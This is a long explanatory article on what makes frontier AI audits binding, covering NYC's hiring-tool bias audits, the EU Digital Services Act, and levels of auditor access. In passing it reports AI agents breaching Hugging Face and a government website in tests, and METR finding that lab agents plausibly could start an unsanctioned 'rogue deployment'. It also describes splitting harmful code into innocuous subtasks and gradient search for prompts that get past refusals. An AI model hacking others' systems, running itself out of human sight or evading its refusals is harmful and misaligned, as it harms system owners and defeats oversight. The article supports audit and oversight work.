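# What makes an AI audit deep enough to constrain developers

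## What an AI audit is and when it binds

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard. The auditor then states whether the claims are true or whether the developer meets the standard. Accountants do much the same for company finances, and testing laboratories do it for electrical goods. AI auditing is far younger, and people use the word "audit" loosely, for anything from a few weeks of testing one model to a team of outsiders working for months inside the company that builds it. Only some audits can change what a developer does rather than just describe it.

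Most proposals for AI audits concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computing used in training instead. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk.

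The largest developers have also published safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. A framework might require extra safeguards before the company releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. By February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These frameworks matter for auditing because outsiders can hold a company to its published rules, although the company can rewrite them.

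### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might connect a model to a simulated company network, instruct it to steal a file, and find that it succeeds in seven of ten attempts. An auditor has to decide whether the developer described its model honestly and whether seven is too many. That result alone does not settle either question, and auditors usually need more than test scores to reach a conclusion.

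The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines an evaluation as one particular test and an "assessment" as a broader judgment on whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may rest on documents and interviews as well as tests. Brundage and colleagues require more of a frontier AI audit. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

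In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR used its existing measurements of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, along with unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It gave a verdict on Anthropic's reasoning rather than a score. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They also wrote that frontier auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when most outside testers had no more access than an ordinary customer.

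Five organisations come up often in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, runs on donations and accepts model access and free usage, but no payment, from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Apollo Research tests models for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, which means covertly working against the developer in pursuit of some other goal. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, who argues in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Scaling Laws*, that auditors should examine whole organisations and not single models. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that evaluates frontier systems to give governments an empirical picture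 of how safe they are. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which by November 2026 had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Outside checking became a pressing political question in 2026 because AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, broke into other people's computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions afterwards, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Within weeks, the White House finalised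 a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking powers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In September, the heads of leading AI companies promised to let in outside evaluators, and several companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The incidents also cast doubt on the usual form of outside testing, which examined the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach because the problem arose much earlier in development.

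### The five links

Letting evaluators in does not by itself constrain anyone. For an audit to do that, five things have to hold together:

1. There is a standard that the developer can fail. Some possible result would count against it, and both sides know beforehand which.
2. The auditor has enough access to see whether the developer fails it.
3. The auditor's tests can find the failure if it is there.
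4. The auditor is free to report the failure to people outside the company.
5. A consequence follows: the developer must fix, delay, restrict or withdraw something.

Writers on the subject tend to name only some of these. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations from inside a company may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Brundage and colleagues stress a meaningful standard and strong incentives to comply with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) starts its list of what evaluators need with expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the other two items, sufficient access and freedom to publish. All four items concern the evaluator, and none commits Anthropic to act on what the evaluator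 finds.

An invented example shows why all five links matter. Shortly before release, a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help with a cyberattack. The developer bases this claim on the model's lack of skill, not on filters that block bad requests. The claim is false, because with good tools and enough computing power the model can break into a practice network from start to finish in three out of ten attempts. If every link holds, the developer has agreed in advance that even one complete break-in disproves the claim. The auditor tests the release version with the filters off, sees the three break-ins and publishes the finding, and the developer may not release the model until it has dealt with the problem.

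If nobody had defined "useful" before the audit, the auditor could present the same three break-ins and the developer would still dispute them. The developer would reply that the practice network had no human defenders and that a patient amateur could find the same steps in a textbook, so the help was not useful. These points may be fair. But without a standard set beforehand, the two sides would have no way to settle the argument, and the release would go ahead in the meantime.

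Suppose instead that the standard is precise, but the auditor can only use the public version with its filters on, and the model refuses every request. A refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have carried out the attack, so the auditor cannot test the claim. Something similar happened with GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, tested early versions, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI conceded in its documentation, which METR quotes in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that a reliable judgment would need both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

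A third way an audit can fail is by testing the right model badly. An agent's success depends on its harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and the chance to retry, and on its budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An auditor who used only the smaller budget might see a model fail ten times out of ten and conclude, in good faith, that it lacks the skill. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and defend their assumptions, including the assumption that they have done enough elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. They add that many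 of these assumptions currently have no good justification.

Next, suppose the auditor finds the break-ins but has signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer files the report away, and customers, regulators and rival companies never learn of it. Publishing a conclusion without its context can do nearly as much damage, because readers will find it hard to judge. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists six kinds of context that readers need: who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, how it worked, what access and resources the auditor had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it.

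In the last version, the audit works, but nothing requires the developer to act on the finding. The auditor publishes it in full, newspapers report it, and the developer says that it takes the matter seriously and releases the model on the planned date without breaking any rule. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if regulation is to rest on evaluations, it should require a halt to development when the results are unacceptable.

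Limited access or weak tests can lead an auditor to give a dangerous model a clean report, which the developer can then show to customers and legislators. That seems worse than having no audit. Gagging the auditor or attaching no consequences to the findings is less harmful, because a correct finding still exists, and a whistleblower or a later law may force the developer to act on it.

The chain is also more likely to fail than any single link. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. In practice the links are unlikely to be independent, because under a voluntary arrangement the same developer negotiates the access, the timing and the terms of publication. The developer can therefore weaken or strengthen several links at once, depending on how strict an audit it wants.

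### Nominal and binding audits

An audit is binding if an adverse finding obliges the developer to fix, delay, restrict or withdraw something. An adverse finding is the auditor's conclusion that a claim is false or a standard is unmet. All five links have to hold for an audit to bind. An audit is nominal if its result could not have changed what the developer does. A reader can often identify a nominal audit by imagining the opposite result and asking what the developer would then have had to do differently.

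METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not bind the developers. METR worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asks people not to say that it "audited" either model.

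Calling an audit nominal or binding does not rate its quality. A thorough and correct audit can still be nominal, and a binding one can enforce a standard so lax that every developer passes it.

Many cases fall between the two definitions because a finding can lead a developer to act without obliging it to. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found safety problems that developers addressed before release, though the developers took part voluntarily. There is a serious argument for keeping audits voluntary. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Non-binding audits can also inform later rules. *Trust but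 Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach partly by arguing that it generates evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for settled policy.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's recent bills on AI auditors, worries about the opposite danger, that companies will test models just for show, to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The record of voluntary audits does not settle the disagreement. Developers have accepted repairs before a launch, but a repair usually costs much less than postponing the launch. They may respond differently to a finding that would delay them by several months with competitors close behind, and goodwill seems unreliable in that situation.

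The agreements of autumn 2026 go much further than the GPT-4 pilots but still do not bind developers. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for keeping, in many cases, the right to approve the members of the outside teams. The Associated Press noted in La Nación that both companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A damning report from METR could embarrass Anthropic badly, especially as the company prepares to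 sell shares to the public, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model.

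## What is examined, and against which standard

An audit cannot constrain a developer that has no way to fail it. This can happen because nobody has set a pass mark, or because the auditor examines so little of the developer that the dangerous part is missed. New York City's law on hiring software has had both problems. It is a useful example of how an audit requirement can fail because the software is much simpler than a frontier model and researchers have studied the law closely.

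### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

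The required audit measures whether the tool favours some groups over others by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool picks candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

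In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), résumé-screening software advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. If a tool scores candidates instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and compares those shares in the same way.

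A tool cannot fail the audit, however low its ratio. Federal agencies that enforce employment law have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discriminatory impact. The city adopted the federal calculation without the threshold. Another of its worked examples concerns software that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of the Asian women score above the median, against 75% of the Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would have to publish it but could keep using the software. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

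Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, a company that gives a résumé-scoring tool 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. Another company using the same software could give the interview 40% and the score 30% and need no audit, and a rejected applicant would have no way to know which weights either company used.

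The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out in its case study of the law. The department does not approve auditors or set requirements for the test data they can use when an employer's own records are insufficient. An employer may restrict those records to a particular period or region if the audit explains why.

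### What the audits found, and what they missed

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Only 13 of the audit reports were distinct, because some employers had posted the same report from a shared software vendor.

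These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

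Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear motive. A poor ratio on a public website could help someone sue, whereas the fine for breaking the city's law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation.

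Even the good results may be less good than they look, because the calculations leave out applicants whose race or sex is missing from the records. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. They showed that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once the missing applicants are taken into account. In the city's own résumé example, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If just 22 of those people were Black applicants whom the software rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

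The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department, a serious flaw because enforcement depends on complaints. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

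Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more careful ones, but it will not make them binding. Employers are fined for skipping the audit or the notices, not for using software that does badly. An employer with a ratio of 0.33 and a properly posted summary has met its audit duty in full. Gerchick and colleagues note that some early news coverage told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software free of racial and gender bias, which is hard to reconcile with these rules.

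Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had still led some New York employers to stop using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. A bad ratio can also create legal risk under other laws. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that this raises the risk of using a tool whose data show such effects. A lawsuit could therefore impose the consequence that the city's law lacks, but somebody would have to bring it, and the prospect of being sued gives an employer with doubtful software another reason not to publish its audit.

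### Verdicts on vague duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor must give a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the verdict is plain positive, the company must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

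The auditor has to judge whether a platform has met its duty under the Act to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, before regulators or courts had settled what those words require in practice. The EU's auditing rules also require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an auditor with no other measure of "effective" is likely to start from those. The company can easily dispute a negative verdict on such a duty, and anyone else would struggle to check a positive one.

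### Examining the wrong part of a developer

A bias audit examines one definite thing, the hiring tool. A frontier developer has many models, and the danger may come from the software around a model or the security of the building it runs in. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a developer and treat the result as if it described the whole. A reader of such an audit may misjudge the risk even if everything in the report is true. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

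An auditor may examine the wrong system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Developers run many versions of a model at once, including early test versions, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might establish that a company's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks while the company's engineers use a version that no outsider has examined, with no filters and direct access to the internal network. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face were also not part of a product that customers were using.

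Even if the auditor examines the right system, the company may later change its settings. A model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use and the rules that send a request to one model or another. For example, an auditor might test a model in June with a strict filter and no web access. In August, after customers complain about refusals, the company relaxes the filter and lets the model browse the web. The model itself is the same, and the June report is still on the company's website, but it describes settings that are no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

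Parts of an AI system that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to write a password-stealing program when asked in a chat. Its developer might also sell an agent that divides large jobs into small ones and passes them to the model one at a time. If the agent divides the password-stealing program into 20 ordinary-looking programming tasks, the model may complete them all. An auditor who tested the chat window and the agent's tools separately would find nothing wrong with either. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may do little harm inside strong controls, so an auditor who looked only at the model would overstate the risk.

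The last of the four errors concerns security. A company might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on poorly guarded research servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the protections that impressed the auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen, and other thefts have probably happened without the public knowing.

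One proposal is to audit the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A large amount of unexplained computing in the hardware records could mean a training run or an internal deployment that nobody has mentioned to the auditor. Knowing who wrote a document and what that person stood to gain helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

This would catch much more than a test of one model, but it makes a pass mark harder to set. A ban on any successful break-in to a named practice network is easy to check, whereas a requirement that the company "manage its risks adequately" covers everything but leaves the company a lot of room to argue. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a standard method for combining so many kinds of evidence into one assessment. In the meantime, a law or contract could attach consequences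 to a short list of specific tests and require the developer to name every system the tests must cover, including internal ones. That would address portfolio blindness without requiring the auditor to reach a single verdict on the entire company, though it would do less about the other three errors.

### Whose standard

An auditor could judge a frontier developer against the company's own safety framework, against a baseline set by a state, or using a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The choice among these can determine the result of the audit even when nobody disputes the facts.

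The model in the earlier example breaks into a practice network in three out of ten attempts. All the figures in this example are invented, but its developer's framework might require stronger safeguards before release if a model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, while the state might require them if it succeeds in at least one in ten. The model would then need stronger safeguards under the state's standard but not under the developer's.

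| Standard | What triggers stronger safeguards | Result at three successes in ten | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's framework | Five or more successes in ten | Pass | The developer |
| State baseline | One or more successes in ten | Fail | The state |
| Safety case | No convincing argument that release is safe as planned | Depends on the evidence | No fixed threshold; the auditor judges |

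An auditor using the framework would correctly report that the developer had kept its promises. An auditor using the baseline would use the same ten attempts to stop the release until the developer added the safeguards. Under a safety case, the developer would have to argue that the model was safe to release despite the three break-ins, perhaps because its filters block almost all such requests and its staff quickly spot the rest. The auditor would then test the filters and the monitoring, because the whole argument depends on them.

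A cautious company might set a stricter threshold than a timid legislature, say one success in ten rather than five. The more lasting difference between the two standards is who can change the threshold. A developer that fails its own framework could raise the threshold before its next model, and an auditor who checked only for consistency would have nothing to object to. To raise the threshold in the state's baseline, the developer would have to persuade the state. Auditing companies against their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a strict, exact threshold.

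Still, there are good reasons to start with companies' own rules. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, and governments have little experience writing such rules. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* describes similar approaches in New York and in Illinois, which has added a duty to undergo audits. Such verification can catch a company that breaks its commitments, but it does much less about commitments that were too weak to begin with.

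External standards have gaps as well. Brundage and colleagues compared several standards with the four kinds of risk they think audits should cover. They found that company policies and the California and New York laws only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers both. The two state laws leave out what the researchers call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. A company could therefore pass even a flawless audit against California's law while its chatbot made many users dependent on it.

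Safety cases can adapt to risks that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. They also suit systems whose parts are safe alone but unsafe together, because the developer has to argue about the system as people will use it. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report came close to this kind of audit. But the developer writes the argument and chooses which claims to defend, and two competent auditors might disagree about whether it succeeds, so the audit depends heavily on the auditor's skill and willingness to reject the argument. A safety case can still bind a developer if everyone agrees beforehand that the developer won't release the system until the auditor accepts the argument.

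### Do fixed standards go out of date?

The main objection to setting thresholds in law is that AI changes too fast for them, and New York's experience gives this some support. The city needed two rounds of proposals and public comment, and well over a year, to turn Local Law 144 into final rules, even though it mostly borrowed a calculation that federal agencies already used. Brundage and colleagues use a one-year measure for frontier models, so a threshold written at New York's pace could apply to models that no longer counted as frontier. *Trust but Verify* describes the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early risks locking in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm.

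Fixed standards may also encourage companies to do as little as possible, as Matt O'Shaughnessy warned about legal requirements in general. The New York audits support his warning. The department described its calculations as minimum requirements and invited auditors to explain more, but Wright and colleagues found that most reports contained the required tables with very little explanation, and none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Wright and colleagues also cite research in education and science showing that measurements become less reliable when important decisions depend on them, especially near a numerical cut-off. For example, a developer whose framework set the limit at 50% might stop testing after seeing its model succeed in 45% of attempts.

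However, employers in New York did the minimum even though the law set no threshold. That minimum was posting some tables, whereas a threshold of 0.8 would also have required them to fix or abandon any tool that fell below it. Grudging compliance therefore seems better with a meaningful threshold than without one. Publishing the work behind an audit could also help. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality, which would encourage more thorough reviews.

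The worry that standards will go out of date is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to make the numbers easy to revise, not to let developers set them. A legislature could write the consequence into law, such as a ban on selling models over the limit, and have a technical body update the tests and limits every year. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors under government-approved standards. California has asked a group of experts to advise it by November 2026 on whether to define an adequate audit.

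Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of the tools its law covers, and that definition is a large part of why so few employers have posted an audit. Frontier developers have much more money at stake than those employers did, and far more of the technical knowledge a standards body would need. The body would probably have to publish its reasons whenever it relaxed a limit, and rely on experts the developers do not employ. Even then, a few fixed tests will miss some dangers, so it makes sense to require a safety case as well. A model that broke into the practice network too often would fail whatever its developer argued. If it passed, the developer would still have to make a convincing argument about the risks the tests did not cover.

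## How much access an auditor needs

Even with a clear pass mark, an auditor needs enough access to the developer to tell whether it has passed, and how much is enough depends on the claim being checked. An ordinary customer account is enough to check that a public chatbot refuses a particular request. But to check that the underlying model is incapable of carrying out the request, or that the company's own engineers never run the model without its filters, the auditor needs access that only the developer can provide.

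The usual names for the types of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal information, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the model itself. Outside-the-box access covers the records around the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and decisions. The paper argues that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work.

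### Black-box access

In the weakest arrangement, the auditor gets no access before release and then tests the same product as any customer, with the filters on and a limit on how many requests one account can send. The filters can hide what the model can do, and the limit may leave the auditor with too few attempts for a reliable result. The public already has access to anything dangerous the auditor finds.

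An auditor with black-box access before release can do much better, provided the developer also switches off the filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse requests. With this access, the auditor can discover that the model in the earlier example can break into a practice network, which it does in three of ten attempts. A break-in disproves the developer's claim even if the auditor knows nothing about the model's internals.

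Failed attempts are much harder to interpret. A model that fails every time may lack the skill, need better instructions, or not have tried. Some developers let evaluators read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Charnock and colleagues think this can help to distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit. For example, a model might identify the right weakness in the network and then decide not to exploit it. An auditor would interpret that very differently from a transcript in which the model never finds the weakness. But the chain of thought is only text that the model produces, and a black-box auditor cannot check it against the model's internal computations.

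### Gray-box access

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A black-box auditor sees only the tokens the model picks. A gray-box auditor may also see the probabilities, which developers usually supply as logarithms (log-probabilities).

Access to log-probabilities can save an auditor a lot of testing. Suppose one command would complete an attack, and the model has a 5% chance of writing it when asked. An auditor who asks ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the command (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). An auditor with log-probabilities can calculate the 5% chance without waiting for the command to appear.

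The method works less well for long tasks. A break-in might take hundreds of steps, and the model could succeed by many different routes, so the auditor can infer little about its chance of completing the whole job from the probability of one command, and still has to let it try.

Gray-box access can also include some of the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. These give the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. However, the auditor sees only the internal information the developer agrees to supply, and cannot change the model. The auditor therefore can't find out whether a little extra training would make the model succeed where it now fails.

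### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of successful attacks and test it again. If it now breaks into the network regularly, much of the skill was probably there already. The result matters if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, or if a thief might steal the weights and do the same. METR could not run this test on GPT-4.

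White-box auditors can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. With gradients, an auditor can search systematically for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals instead of guessing. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, in which access to a model's internal state allowed more effective attacks and more robust results than black-box queries alone.

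White-box access makes a clean result more believable, but not certain. Nobody can yet read a complete list of a model's abilities from its weights, so a search that finds nothing may only mean that the auditor searched badly. An auditor could also understand one model perfectly and still not know whether the company uses that model, what tools are connected to it, or who can run it without filters.

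### Outside-the-box access

An auditor can answer those questions from the company's records. The records can also show how the company got its own test results, including whether it tested a version trained to refuse and how many runs it left out. Charnock and colleagues argue that such information helps outsiders find blind spots in a developer's testing and check its claims more accurately.

METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much an auditor can learn from a company's records that it might miss in months of testing the released models. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But in the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a factor above two seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated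 from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference mattered because a dramatic acceleration of Anthropic's research is a warning sign under the company's safety framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

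METR published that review alongside a larger study of the same question. From 12 August to 29 October, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, internal analyses and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to extracts in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

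METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the following year and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This seems a strong argument for deep access, since an evaluator with only the first batch of data could not have known that the next batch would change its understanding.

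A weakness of records is that the auditor depends on the people who kept them. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It saw sample tasks and how Anthropic had scored them, but the scores were still Anthropic's own. Document reviews can have a similar gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, judged whether the company had explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported its claims and whether METR agreed with those claims. It did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave certain non-public evidence out of the report.

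An auditor therefore needs both the model and the records. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR used both in its Frontier Risk Report. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information, including how the companies used those models in their own work. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Tests of a public chatbot could not have supported that conclusion, because it depended on the companies' internal models and how the companies monitored them.

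### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". It doesn't explain what these terms mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to clarify this.

AL1, the first level, gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information. Charnock and colleagues match it to the code's "best practice" and think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 gives evaluators gray-box access and substantial information. They match it to "the state of the art" and suggest it for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3 gives evaluators white-box access and comprehensive information, and they match it to "more innovative" processes. These matches are their own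 interpretation of the code, and they note that the standards may change.

On this reading, a developer could satisfy the words "best practice" by granting the kind of access that Casper and colleagues considered insufficient. That may be reasonable for a small update. But Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation's results, as it does in every binding audit. A law that made release depend on an audit but guaranteed the auditor only AL1 would therefore let the auditor decide whether a model is released on very little evidence.

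Time is part of access too. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no time before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor with a month can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again, while one with four days mostly has to use existing tests. But longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

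Apollo Research attributes the Hugging Face breach to a stage of development before the model was finished. Even a month of white-box access to the finished model would come too late for a problem like that. Apollo therefore argues for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's while the company is still training and testing the model.

Real arrangements don't always fit the three levels. In its autumn study of Anthropic, METR had 11 weeks and far more information than most evaluators get, but no access to the unreleased models. Someone who knew only that METR had "high access" might assume that it had tested those models. An audit report should state the model access, the information and the time separately. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, calls for enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under evaluation, which seems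 the right principle. Auditors need white-box access to check claims about what a model cannot do, and the company's records to check claims about how engineers use it.

### How much confidence the access buys

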